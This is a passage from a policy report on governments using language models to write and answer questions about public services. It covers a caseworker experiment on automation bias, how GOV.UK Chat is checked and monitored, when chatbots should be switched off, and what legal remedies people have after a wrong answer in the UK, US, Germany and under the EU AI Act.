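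One draft listed "tumour in the belly" as a cause of night sweats. The original named an insulinoma, a usually benign growth in the pancreas. The new phrase was short and easy to understand, as the instructions required, but it distorted the meaning and could have frightened readers.

The researchers could count only the errors that someone found. To estimate how many both reviewers missed, they would have needed another expert to check the finished articles independently.

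### The caseworker experiment

The most direct evidence on whether trained staff notice a model's mistakes comes from Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. They advise clients but don't decide claims. They had an average of four years' experience.

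Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer depends on the client's age and disability status. The researchers took the questions from a set of 770 that they had built around common errors in real cases, and at least two experts confirmed each answer. The questions were deliberately difficult, and guessing would score 20% to 25%.

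The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. Models had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers chose whether each caseworker saw a correct or a wrong one. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels: 53%, 60%, 67%, 73%, 80%, 87%, 93%, 96%, 98% and 100%. They asked all the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools.

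| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because they were right more often than caseworkers working without one. But the gains levelled off once the chatbot was about 80% accurate. A caseworker who accepted every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, but the average was 76%. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think a lack of trust explains it.

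The averages don't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one, and could compare the two.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

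Three-quarters of caseworkers who worked alone answered the easy questions correctly, compared with fewer than a third of those who saw a wrong suggestion. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

The caseworkers also couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They didn't agree with accurate chatbots noticeably more often than with inaccurate ones. They took a median of 37 seconds a question with a chatbot and 38 without, so the suggestions saved almost no time.

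### What the experiment implies for review

Like these caseworkers, an official who checks a model's draft must decide whether to accept a fluent answer from a machine. A rough estimate, based on the caseworkers' scores with wrong suggestions, is that the official would catch about 30% of errors on rules that most staff know and 13% on the hardest ones. The true rates would be a little higher, because a caseworker could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong answer.

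Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. A reviewer who rejected a correct rule in a draft would replace it with a wrong one, so review can add errors as well as remove them. This is most likely when the reviewer is less accurate on the subject than the model.

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. As a rough estimate, suggestions would therefore do more harm than good if more than about 19% of them were wrong. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away 9, so suggestions would do more harm than good only if more than 83% were wrong. An agency would therefore gain most from a chatbot on unfamiliar rules, but its staff are also least likely to notice mistakes about those rules.

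The experiment probably understates what a good reviewer can do. The caseworkers couldn't look anything up, only 4% called themselves very familiar with the material, and 37% failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. A benefits expert with the regulations open and an hour to check the draft should do much better. The results better reflect what happens when a busy official approves a draft from memory.

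### Why fluent text and rare errors are hard to check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own knowledge or the evidence contradicts it. Many caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions on easy questions must have shown this bias, because they would have answered correctly alone. On hard questions, most of those who followed wrong suggestions would not have known the answer anyway, so ignorance better explains their errors.

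Fluent writing makes errors harder for reviewers to catch because it lacks the usual signs of carelessness. A reviewer who finds two spelling mistakes in a colleague's draft may check the figures more closely. A model's draft rarely contains spelling mistakes, even when its figures are wrong.

Reviewers may also become less careful when errors are rare. If 1 draft in 100 contains a serious error and a reviewer reads five drafts a week, she will see one about every five months. Nearly all her careful checking finds nothing, and skipping it usually has no visible consequence. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers were more likely to agree with the chatbot the more often they had already agreed with it. This may reflect the same effect, or it may be that some people are more inclined to agree.

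An employer can add to the pressure on reviewers. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), published by the UK's Government Communications, warns that people can't oversee a model properly without enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to challenge its output. Staff may also assume that their organisation would not have given them an unreliable tool. If managers introduced the tool to save time, an official who spends two hours checking a page may seem to be defeating its purpose, and the check can become a formality.

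### Ways to catch more errors

Reviewers will probably catch more errors if they read the source before the draft. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers who answered easy questions alone were right 75% of the time. A reviewer who writes down the conditions for the Home Warmth Grant from the regulations before opening the draft can compare her answer with the model's and look again wherever they differ. The study did not test this approach, so its benefit is an inference from the results.

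The direction of a line-by-line check also matters. Because a check of the draft against the source can miss omissions, a reviewer also has to take each element of the source and look for it in the draft. The Home Warmth Grant clause has these:

- the person is 66 or over;
- they have lived in the UK throughout the two years before applying;
- absence because of their own or a partner's service in the armed forces doesn't count against them;
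- the department receives the application, so posting it is not enough;
- it arrives before 5 April.

The bad rewrite in the earlier example fails on four of the five items on this list, and someone using the list could find all four failures in a few minutes. Without it, the same person might find the rewrite friendly and clear, and approve it.

Checking an intermediate version can also help. At Apotheken Umschau, one model now shortens long texts into a fixed structure, editors check the short version for gaps and hallucinations, and another model then simplifies it. Ballwieser and colleagues report that this reduced structural problems and editing time. The Dutch researchers who turned government letters into bullet points before rewriting them had a similar experience.

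Other measures are less certain to help. Exact quotations from the policy beside each answer would let staff check the answer themselves, if they have time. Earlier research found that citations increase people's trust, but that helps only when the answer is right. Gosciak and colleagues are still studying whether citations improve accuracy. They found limited evidence for warnings, which may also make people doubt correct answers. Confidence scores from the model may not help when people and models make the same mistakes. A second model could act as the reviewer, but the models that marked rewrites in *A Generative AI approach for creating and validating simplified versions* tended to overrate them.

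An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping drafts with known errors into their normal work and removing those drafts before publication. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, they catch an estimated 70%. The planted errors should resemble the ones that models make, such as a missing exception, because a misspelt heading would be too easy to spot.

### The arithmetic of review

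Suppose 10 in 100 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of those. They catch seven, and 3 in 100 texts go out wrong. If they caught only 19%, the overall share in the Los Angeles experiment, 8 in 100 would go out wrong. The general formula is:

Texts published wrong = number of texts × share with a serious error × (1 − share of errors caught)

A model can write far more drafts than staff can check carefully. The table shows an agency with 400 hours a year for review. The exact error-detection rates are invented, based on the assumption that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time.

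| Texts a year | Review time per text | Errors caught | Texts published wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 hours | 70% | 6 |
| 800 | 30 minutes | 50% | 40 |
| 2,000 | 12 minutes | 30% | 140 |

The agency publishes ten times as many texts in the last row as in the first, but 23 times as many wrong ones, even though all of them have had human review. The extra 1,800 texts may help many people, so the agency has to weigh that benefit against the harm from the additional errors, bearing in mind that texts written by hand contain errors too.

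A better model can make up for hurried checking. If only 2 in 100 drafts had a serious error and reviewers caught 30% of those errors, 1.4 in 100 texts would be published with one, fewer than with the weaker model and careful reviewers. Adding a second reviewer helps less reliably. If two reviewers each independently caught 70% of the weaker model's errors, 0.9 in 100 texts would be published with one. But two editors without medical training would probably both miss errors that only a doctor would spot, and each might check less carefully because the other was also checking.

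More review is worth paying for when an error would be expensive. Suppose an extra hour of review per text costs £40 and raises the share of errors caught from 70% to 80%. If 10 of every 100 drafts contain an error, the agency spends £4,000 per 100 drafts to prevent one more wrong text. If that text would have led 20 people to miss a grant of £300 each, the extra review saves them £6,000. The same spending would not be justified for pages about library opening times.

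Editing and reviewing a model's draft can also take longer than writing from scratch. In the German trial, editing and expert review of a detailed disease guide took an average of 3 hours 59 minutes with the weaker model and 2 hours 21 minutes with the better one. Suppose a skilled writer could produce the same guide in three hours and the expert check took another 30 minutes. The weaker model would then add 29 minutes per guide, while the better one would save 69.

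Apotheken Umschau's routine process now takes four to five hours an article, and Ballwieser and colleagues put the saving at up to two-thirds compared with external translators. An agency with a fast in-house writer would save less. *Rezension* (Massa, 2026), a review of a German handbook on using AI for plain language, quotes the handbook's similar conclusion that the potential savings are massive but don't come at the push of a button. An agency can increase its apparent savings by checking less, so it should report review time alongside the number of errors caught.

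### What replaces prior review for live answers

No official approves a GOV.UK Chat answer in the ten seconds or so before it appears. In the transparency record that the Government Digital Service (GDS) published during the pilots, the entry for human review mentions only one reviewer, the user, who can check the linked pages. In earlier research, GDS found that some users believed they would spot any inaccuracy, and others believed an answer based on GOV.UK couldn't be inaccurate. The developers responded by explaining the risks when people first open the chatbot. But the caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't recognise a bad chatbot, even with training and experience.

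The Service therefore has to do most of the checking itself. Before a wider trial in 2024, subject experts at the tax authority helped score the chatbot's answers, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* adds that the team compared the answers with examples by content designers. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute helped test the chatbot's resistance to misuse and other risks before the 2026 launch.

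Testing has to continue because the model, the software and the guidance all change. The Government Digital Service measures the effect of every change to the system and abandons those that don't work. But a better overall score can hide new mistakes. If a new model raises the score on 1,000 test questions from 900 correct to 920, it may have fixed 50 answers and broken 30. Someone needs to read those 30 before the new model goes live.

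Changes to the guidance are harder to test because departments edit pages every day. Staff could link each test question to the pages its answer depends on, and ask it again whenever one of those pages changes. They would also have to update the expected answer.

Once the chatbot is in use, experts read samples of its conversations, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for a person to review. In its description of this monitoring, the Service doesn't explain what triggers a flag. Useful triggers would include several users disputing the same answer, a sudden rise in refusals on one subject, and a failed update to the search index.

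People also need a way to reach a human adviser, preferably one who can see the conversation so that they don't have to start again. But advisers who rely on the same chatbot may repeat its mistake. The easy questions in Los Angeles show how readily a person who knows the right answer can abandon it. An adviser handling a disputed answer should start from the guidance or the caller's record.

### What sampling misses

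A random sample can easily miss an error that affects few people. Suppose 20 of the 15,000 questions asked in the weeks before GOV.UK Chat's official launch had received a wrong answer about the armed forces exception. A sample of 500 conversations would have had about a 50% chance of missing all of them.

An expert could also read Margaret's conversation and see nothing wrong, because she never mentioned the army. To find such errors, assessors would have to compare the answer with the full guidance and ask which missing facts could change it. They could also oversample "you don't qualify" answers, since the people who get them are the least likely to complain.

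Some failures are never recorded. The Government Digital Service stores a question only after checking it for personal data. If a user included a phone number and gave up when the software rejected the question, reviewers would have no conversation to sample.

The volume of conversations limits how much staff can read. In the web pilot, the team marked about one answer in 22. At 50,000 questions a day, the same share would be nearly 2,300 answers. At three minutes per answer, that would take about 15 full-time staff.

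### Correcting answers and switching the chatbot off

When an assessor finds a wrong answer, the developers can only improve the search or the instructions for all questions, because the Service has ruled out fixes aimed at single questions. That takes time. The department responsible can often act faster by rewriting the page, for example by moving the armed forces exception next to the residence rule. Until one of these changes corrects the answer, it would be safer for the chatbot to stop answering questions about the grant and send people to the page.

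Fixing the system doesn't help people who already received the wrong answer. The Service keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so staff could search for others who received it. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, a code linked to each person's sign-in groups their conversations into a history. In principle, the app could use this to show Margaret a correction the next time she opened it, but the transparency record doesn't describe a procedure for doing so. A correction in the app would also miss anyone who had deleted the app or heard the answer from a friend.

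If Margaret waits another year to apply, as the chatbot's answer implied she should, and then learns that she qualified all along, the Service may already have deleted the conversation under the 12-month limit.

A government should also decide in advance when to switch a chatbot off. With clear criteria, New York might have closed its chatbot well before a new mayor went looking for savings. For example, a government could commit to:

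- withdrawing a topic if the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they have no right to a benefit and staff can't correct the cause within a day;
- switching off the whole chatbot if more than 1 in 200 sampled answers could cost someone money or a legal right;
- suspending answers about a page if its latest changes have not reached the search index.

These thresholds are only illustrations, and someone needs the authority to act on them without waiting for a minister. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes a workbook for recording each risk and its owner, and a dashboard for tracking it. *AI and the UK Public Sector* (2026), from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes mandatory incident reporting, periodic audits and sunset clauses. Under a sunset clause, permission to use a system expires unless someone renews it, so a bad chatbot would close without the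 decision New York had to make to shut its own.

### Whether to require approval before anything reaches the public

Supporters of prior approval can argue that monitoring uses citizens to find the errors. Margaret has already decided not to apply by the time an assessor reads her conversation. She had good reason to trust the government's service, and she didn't know which condition to check. Public Sector Network points out that a chatbot that links to the guidance is still not a search engine, because it has already selected the information and given its own answer. A public body that gives such an answer should have someone who knows the rules vouch for it.

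Approval may also take less time than it seems. Officials could approve the common answers in advance, as USAGov did for its chatbot about scams. Even approving 50,000 individual answers a day, at three minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours to answer the same questions by phone at ten minutes each. If a government can't spare three minutes to check what it tells someone about their income, it could limit the chatbot to simpler subjects.

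Opponents can reply that governments have never required a second official to approve each sentence a helpline adviser says, even though advisers make mistakes too. Approval also doesn't guarantee that people get the right information. Caseworkers with nearly perfect chatbots would have done better to accept every suggestion, and an official with three minutes per answer might make correct answers worse. Approved pages go out of date, and many people can't find the sentence in them that applies to their case.

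Delaying or refusing an answer also harms people. A person who asks at eleven at night and has to wait until morning may turn to a commercial chatbot that no official monitors. If a government's chatbot tells 1,000 people about a benefit they had never heard of and misleads ten, a rule that prevented all 1,010 answers would leave far more people without money they were owed. Nobody would count those people, because there would be no wrong answer to investigate.

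The comparison with helplines is the opponents' best point, but an adviser can ask Margaret why she was abroad, and one adviser's misunderstanding affects only that adviser's callers. A chatbot with a faulty search can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. The supporters' case is strongest for answers that could make someone give up a claim, miss a deadline or lose a right to appeal, and approved answers are practical for these. Testing and monitoring are probably enough for a question about where to find a form.

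The Canton of Zurich's *Maschinelle Übersetzung*, a report on machine translation, makes a similar distinction. It recommends that trained specialists check and revise demanding texts, but treats 95% accuracy as sufficient for general information and less critical messages. If that meant 95% of sentences were correct, a 20-sentence text would contain one wrong sentence on average. Readers could probably tolerate that in a notice about a street festival, but in a letter about an appeal, the wrong sentence might be the one that gives the deadline.

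## Trust, warnings and who bears the loss

Some wrong answers will get past every check. Whether they do harm depends partly on how much people trust an official chatbot. The person who believes a wrong answer usually bears any financial loss it causes.

### Why people trust an official chatbot

In the first trial of GOV.UK Chat, some users dismissed the risk of a wrong answer because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care. In later research, the Government Digital Service found that some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. When an answer looks odd, someone who believes this will probably reword the question instead of doubting the chatbot. Others trusted any answer based on GOV.UK, or expected to spot mistakes themselves.

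The chatbot's appearance affects trust too. Users took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. The designers therefore tried to set the chatbot apart from the rest of GOV.UK with an avatar, animations and the label "experimental". The app version has no avatar beside its messages because phone screens are small. Users said this version felt more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot.

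A short warning on the start page did not work well enough, and neither did a separate page headed "before you start". The team then moved the warnings into the chat as a series of timed messages and asked users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained what hallucination is and that a wrong answer can sound confident.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat can give inaccurate information. This share was much higher than in earlier tests, but the team had asked the question differently then, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

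GOV.UK Chat's warning messages described errors as a limitation of all generative AI, so that users would not think the problem was specific to this tool. This is true, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. It would be more useful to warn them that a flat "no" about a benefit may leave out an exception.

For the app, the designers condensed three introductory messages into one. New users now see three screens covering the chatbot's purpose, the need to check its answers and the use of their data. The Government Digital Service believes the shorter text is just as clear, but the 80% figure comes from the longer version.

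### Whether warnings and links change what people do

A person can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still act on its answer without checking. In an experiment outside government, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

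The second experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), involved 308 people. Explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers.

These results support the links in GOV.UK Chat more than its opening warning. The phrases that worked in the first experiment were part of the answers, whereas GOV.UK Chat's warning is on introductory screens that users see before they ask anything. But the Government Digital Service found that users saw the links as a mark of credibility, so a link may reassure people who never open it.

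People also have little reason to check every answer if most are right. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are inaccurate and checking one takes three minutes. Checking them all would take half an hour per error found. Suppose also, as in an earlier example, that 20 of the 100 questions depend on personal circumstances and account for six of the errors. Checking only those 20 answers would take ten minutes per error, compared with an hour per error for the other 80. A chatbot that attached a specific warning to the riskier answers would make checking more worthwhile.

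### An official service that people should not rely on

Trendall reported that the government launched GOV.UK Chat in the app with a promise of "instant, clear and reliable answers". The Government Digital Service also requires users to accept terms that include "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

The chatbot is meant to save people from reading several pages of guidance, but they can check an answer properly only by reading those pages. People who use it because they find the guidance too hard can't do that check, while those who can find the right exception and apply it to their own case have little need of the chatbot.

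Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council similarly asked, in a comment on the Government Digital Service's blog, why anyone would use a tool that could undermine credibility built up over years. Dixon suggested waiting until hallucinations had been eliminated. The chatbot's lead designer replied that accuracy had improved consistently and that open testing would help the team find weaknesses. That is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't explain why users should suffer the consequences of mistakes in a national service.

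Defenders of the chatbot can point out that phone advisers and web pages are sometimes wrong too, and that helplines rarely warn callers of this at the start. A chatbot that is usually right and comes with a warning that it can be wrong may serve people better than a guess or an old forum post.

This is a strong argument for offering the chatbot. It doesn't settle who should pay for its mistakes, because the same question arises when a human adviser is wrong, and courts were dealing with it long before chatbots existed.

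### When a company's chatbot is wrong

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no reductions after travel.

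Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference.

To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

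The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. It also left open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. The chatbot was probably not a language model like those governments use now, since Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT's release, but this made no difference to the ruling, which depended on the airline's responsibility for its website.

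A benefits claimant could not simply rely on the same argument. The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and a claimant does not usually have that relationship with a government agency. An agency also needs legal authority to pay a benefit, whereas an airline can choose to honour a fare that its chatbot misdescribed.

### When the state's advice is wrong

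The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight who had taken more care than most people would. He received a disability pension, which he would lose if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job. Before 1982, people lost the pension only if they reached that limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced the period to one year.

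In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime as a school bus driver. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn, and the specialist told him the old rule and gave him an official form stating it, which had been correct when the government wrote it in 1981. Richmond asked again in January 1987 and got the same wrong answer. His 1986 earnings of $19,936 were over the limit, so he lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

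Richmond argued for estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. The court rejected his claim by seven votes to two. Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as a law allows, and the law denied Richmond a pension for those six months. The majority reasoned that if an official's mistake could override that law, officials could change the rules on benefits by misstating them.

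Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "a red herring", because Congress had already set aside money for these pensions. He thought the dispute was about the rules for spending it. Justice Marshall, who dissented, stressed that Richmond had asked the right questions and received an official publication in reply.

Richmond could not have sued for negligent misrepresentation instead, as Moffatt did, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for wrongs by its staff excludes all misrepresentation claims. Richmond's case therefore matters more than *Moffatt* for a chatbot such as America.gov's. Someone who received an outdated earnings limit from it could prove exactly what the answer was and still have no right to the money.

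The majority also argued, on practical grounds, that if the government had to pay for its staff's mistakes, it would give less advice, and people who could not afford a lawyer would lose most. A chatbot changes this argument. An agency can't guarantee the performance of hundreds of thousands of employees, but it can test a single system and keep a record of its answers. However, one fault in that system can mislead thousands of people, so the agency could have to pay much more. An agency worried about the cost could limit the chatbot to subjects on which it performs well.

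### People who were wrongly told not to claim

Richmond wanted money that the law did not allow him. Margaret, who asked about the invented Home Warmth Grant, does qualify for it, but a wrong answer stopped her from applying. Paying her would respect the law's conditions, except perhaps the application deadline.

A similar case reached the US Supreme Court in 1981. A Social Security official had wrongly told Ann Hansen that she was not eligible for a benefit, so she left without applying in writing. When she applied about a year later, she received 12 months of back payments. The court refused to treat her as though she had applied on the day she spoke to the official.

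Congress later changed the rule for Social Security. Under a 1989 law, if a person fails to apply for benefits because the agency misinformed her, the agency can treat her as having applied on the day she received the misinformation, or on the day she became eligible if that was later. The *Richmond* opinion cites this law as proof that Congress can help misled claimants when it wants to.

The law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency. A chatbot is neither, so a claimant would have to argue that the agency's staff provided the misinformation through the software. A similar phrase limits a US tax rule that cancels penalties caused by wrong written advice. Congress could remove the doubt by amending both laws to cover automated systems.

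### Britain and Germany

British courts can sometimes make a public body keep a promise under a doctrine called legitimate expectation. A person must normally show that the promise was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The court then considers whether breaking it would be unfair. In the leading case, from 1999, a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled patients a home for life, and the Court of Appeal stopped it from closing the home.

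The health authority had the power to keep its promise, but a department generally has no power to pay a benefit to someone who doesn't meet the legal conditions. A wrong "yes" from GOV.UK Chat would therefore be unlikely to create a right to future payments, though it might help a claimant keep money she had already received. In 2023 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in demanding about £8,600 of Universal Credit back from a woman after officials had assured her she was entitled to it.

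A chatbot's warnings could weaken a citizen's claim that its answer binds the government. The government's lawyers would probably argue that "AI can make mistakes" is a relevant qualification, so no answer counts as a promise. People who rely on general guidance already face a strict test. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court accepted that a tax booklet could in principle bind the tax authority, but found that its wording was not clear enough to support the taxpayers' case.

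Someone who can't win in court may complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates poor administration and can recommend compensation, but ministers can refuse to pay. In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women affected by the government's failure to communicate changes to the State Pension age properly. The government rejected the recommendation that December.

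German law is more helpful to someone in Margaret's position. People have a legal right to advice from the offices that run social benefits, and the courts have developed a remedy called the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, roughly a claim to be restored. If an office breaches its duty to advise and a person loses a benefit as a result, the office must put her in the position she would have been in with correct advice, and she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. For example, the office may have to treat a late application as if it had arrived on time.

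This remedy can't replace a real condition of the benefit, such as the required age or period of work, so it would not have given Richmond his pension. German law has a separate claim for damages when an official's culpable breach of duty causes a loss. For this claim, official information must be complete as well as correct, so leaving out an exception can count as a breach. Under either route, a person misled by a chatbot would have to persuade the court that its answer was official advice or information.

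### Who can rely on automated guidance

Blank and Osofsky, who coined the term simplexity, have also studied the tools that US agencies use to answer legal questions. *Automating Federal Agencies* describes interviews with the federal officials responsible and a detailed examination of the tools, including the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a series of questions and then gives an answer.

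Researchers found that a government tax assistant sometimes allowed a deduction that the taxpayer was not entitled to and sometimes wrongly refused one. These mistakes arose because the tool requires a "yes" or "no" on matters that can be uncertain in law, such as whether an expense is necessary for a business, and not because of hallucination. A taxpayer who claims a deduction because the government's own tool wrongly allowed it may owe both the unpaid tax and a penalty.

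The interviews suggest why agencies overlooked this risk. The people in charge of the tools mostly had technical or project management backgrounds and tended to think that the tools' guidance was not "law". Agency lawyers were not always involved and were often unsure how the tools produced that guidance. The agencies also relied on satisfaction surveys instead of checking whether the answers were right.

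The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, commissioned some of this research. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) notes that agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance, but warns that people may rely on it anyway because the answers seem personal.

ACUS recommends that agencies give users a dated record of the conversation, access to a human adviser and a way to report errors. If an agency reserves the right to depart from the tool's answer, it should say so prominently, including in the record.

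Blank and Osofsky wanted agencies to be bound by their automated guidance, at least so that they could not penalise people who reasonably relied on it. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that ACUS adopted 20 of their recommendations but not this one. ACUS asks agencies only to "consider" whether good-faith reliance should be a defence. Hickman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also thinks agencies should at least offer relief from penalties.

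The case for this minimum is strong. Penalties are meant to punish people for being careless or dishonest, and someone who answered the government's questions truthfully and followed the result has been neither. She would still pay the tax she owed, so the rule would not let an official or a chatbot change the law. A saved record would show what people had entered, which addresses the main objection, that they might enter false facts to get a favourable answer.

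### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, requires people to be told when they are dealing with AI or reading certain texts written by it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the article applies to public services. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the article is interpreted.

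The table shows the dates in force after the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that took effect in July 2026.

| System or text | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers the public | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI-written text published to inform people about public services, without proper human review | Label it visibly as AI-generated or altered | 2 August 2026 |
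| The same text, if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | No visible label | 2 August 2026 |
| A system that generates text | Add a hidden mark that software can detect, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| A stand-alone high-risk system | Meet stricter duties, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

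A public authority that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name must meet the first duty itself. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a vague name such as "assistant" is enough. The Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier ones, which include legal or financial advice and conversations with older people or people with lower literacy. A benefits chatbot could easily fit several of these descriptions.

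A web page about a benefit normally counts as published text, because the Commission includes public administration and services among matters of public interest. An agency that uses a model to rewrite such a page must therefore label it unless both conditions for the exception are met. A chatbot's reply to one person does not count as published text.

The first condition is that someone who knows the subject reviews the text and at least checks the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text does not count. The second condition is that a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing the text, with contact details that the public can easily find. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies.

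The exception gives agencies a good reason to review their texts properly, because few will want an AI label on official guidance. But readers can't tell from a missing label how much the reviewer caught. The results from Los Angeles suggest that a benefits expert could check the facts in good faith and still miss an exception in the benefit rules.

An ordinary information chatbot is probably not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to systems that evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits, or that grant or refuse them, but a chatbot that only explains benefit rules does none of these things. One that collected a person's details and sent the agency an assessment of her eligibility could well come under the stricter rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes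 that the amendment moved the start of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

Chatbots that answer "would I get it?" are harder to classify. A person told "no" may never make a claim, and then no official will decide their case. But an agency can argue that its chatbot only gives information and that an official will decide any claim. In its transparency record for GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service similarly says there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions.

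Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company if that is higher. Each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. Anyone can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but a fine would not compensate a person who lost a benefit. A chatbot can also comply with Article 50 and still give the wrong deadline, because the article covers disclosure, not accuracy.

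### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers every kind of loss.

| Remedy | Who benefits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A saved, dated transcript | Anyone who has to prove what the chatbot told them | It proves the mistake but gives no right to money |
| Protection from penalties | People who paid too little tax or broke a rule because of an answer | It does nothing for people who failed to claim |
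| An earlier claim date | People wrongly told that they did not qualify | They must show that they met the conditions at the time |
| Compensation | People who spent or lost money because of an answer | It is expensive, and the cause of a loss can be hard to prove |
| A public error log | People who received the same wrong answer, and their advisers | Staff have to find the error first |

A transcript is the cheapest of these measures and makes most of the others possible. Moffatt won with the help of a screenshot, but people rarely take one when they see no reason to doubt an answer. GOV.UK Chat's users can read their earlier conversations, but *About GOV.UK Chat* recommends clearing chats before starting a new subject and warns that users then lose access to them. The Government Digital Service keeps a copy for 12 months, but a user who follows this advice no longer has her own. The app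 could offer to send her a dated copy before she clears a chat.

ACUS's recommendation on transcripts could also work against users. If each transcript included a notice that the agency might depart from the answer, a court might decide that it was unreasonable to rely on that answer. Agencies should therefore state clearly with each transcript what people can rely on it for.

Backdating her claim would suit Margaret best. If she asked about the grant in January 2026, received the wrong answer and learned the truth in March 2027, the department would treat her claim as if she had made it in January 2026 and pay her from then. The government would pay only what it would have paid if the chatbot had been right.

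The chatbot's questions did not cover army service, which weakens any objection from the department that Margaret never mentioned it. A fair rule could protect anyone who answered the chatbot's questions honestly, but not people who gave false details or whom the chatbot had clearly told about the exception. This would also give agencies a financial reason to improve their chatbots' questions.

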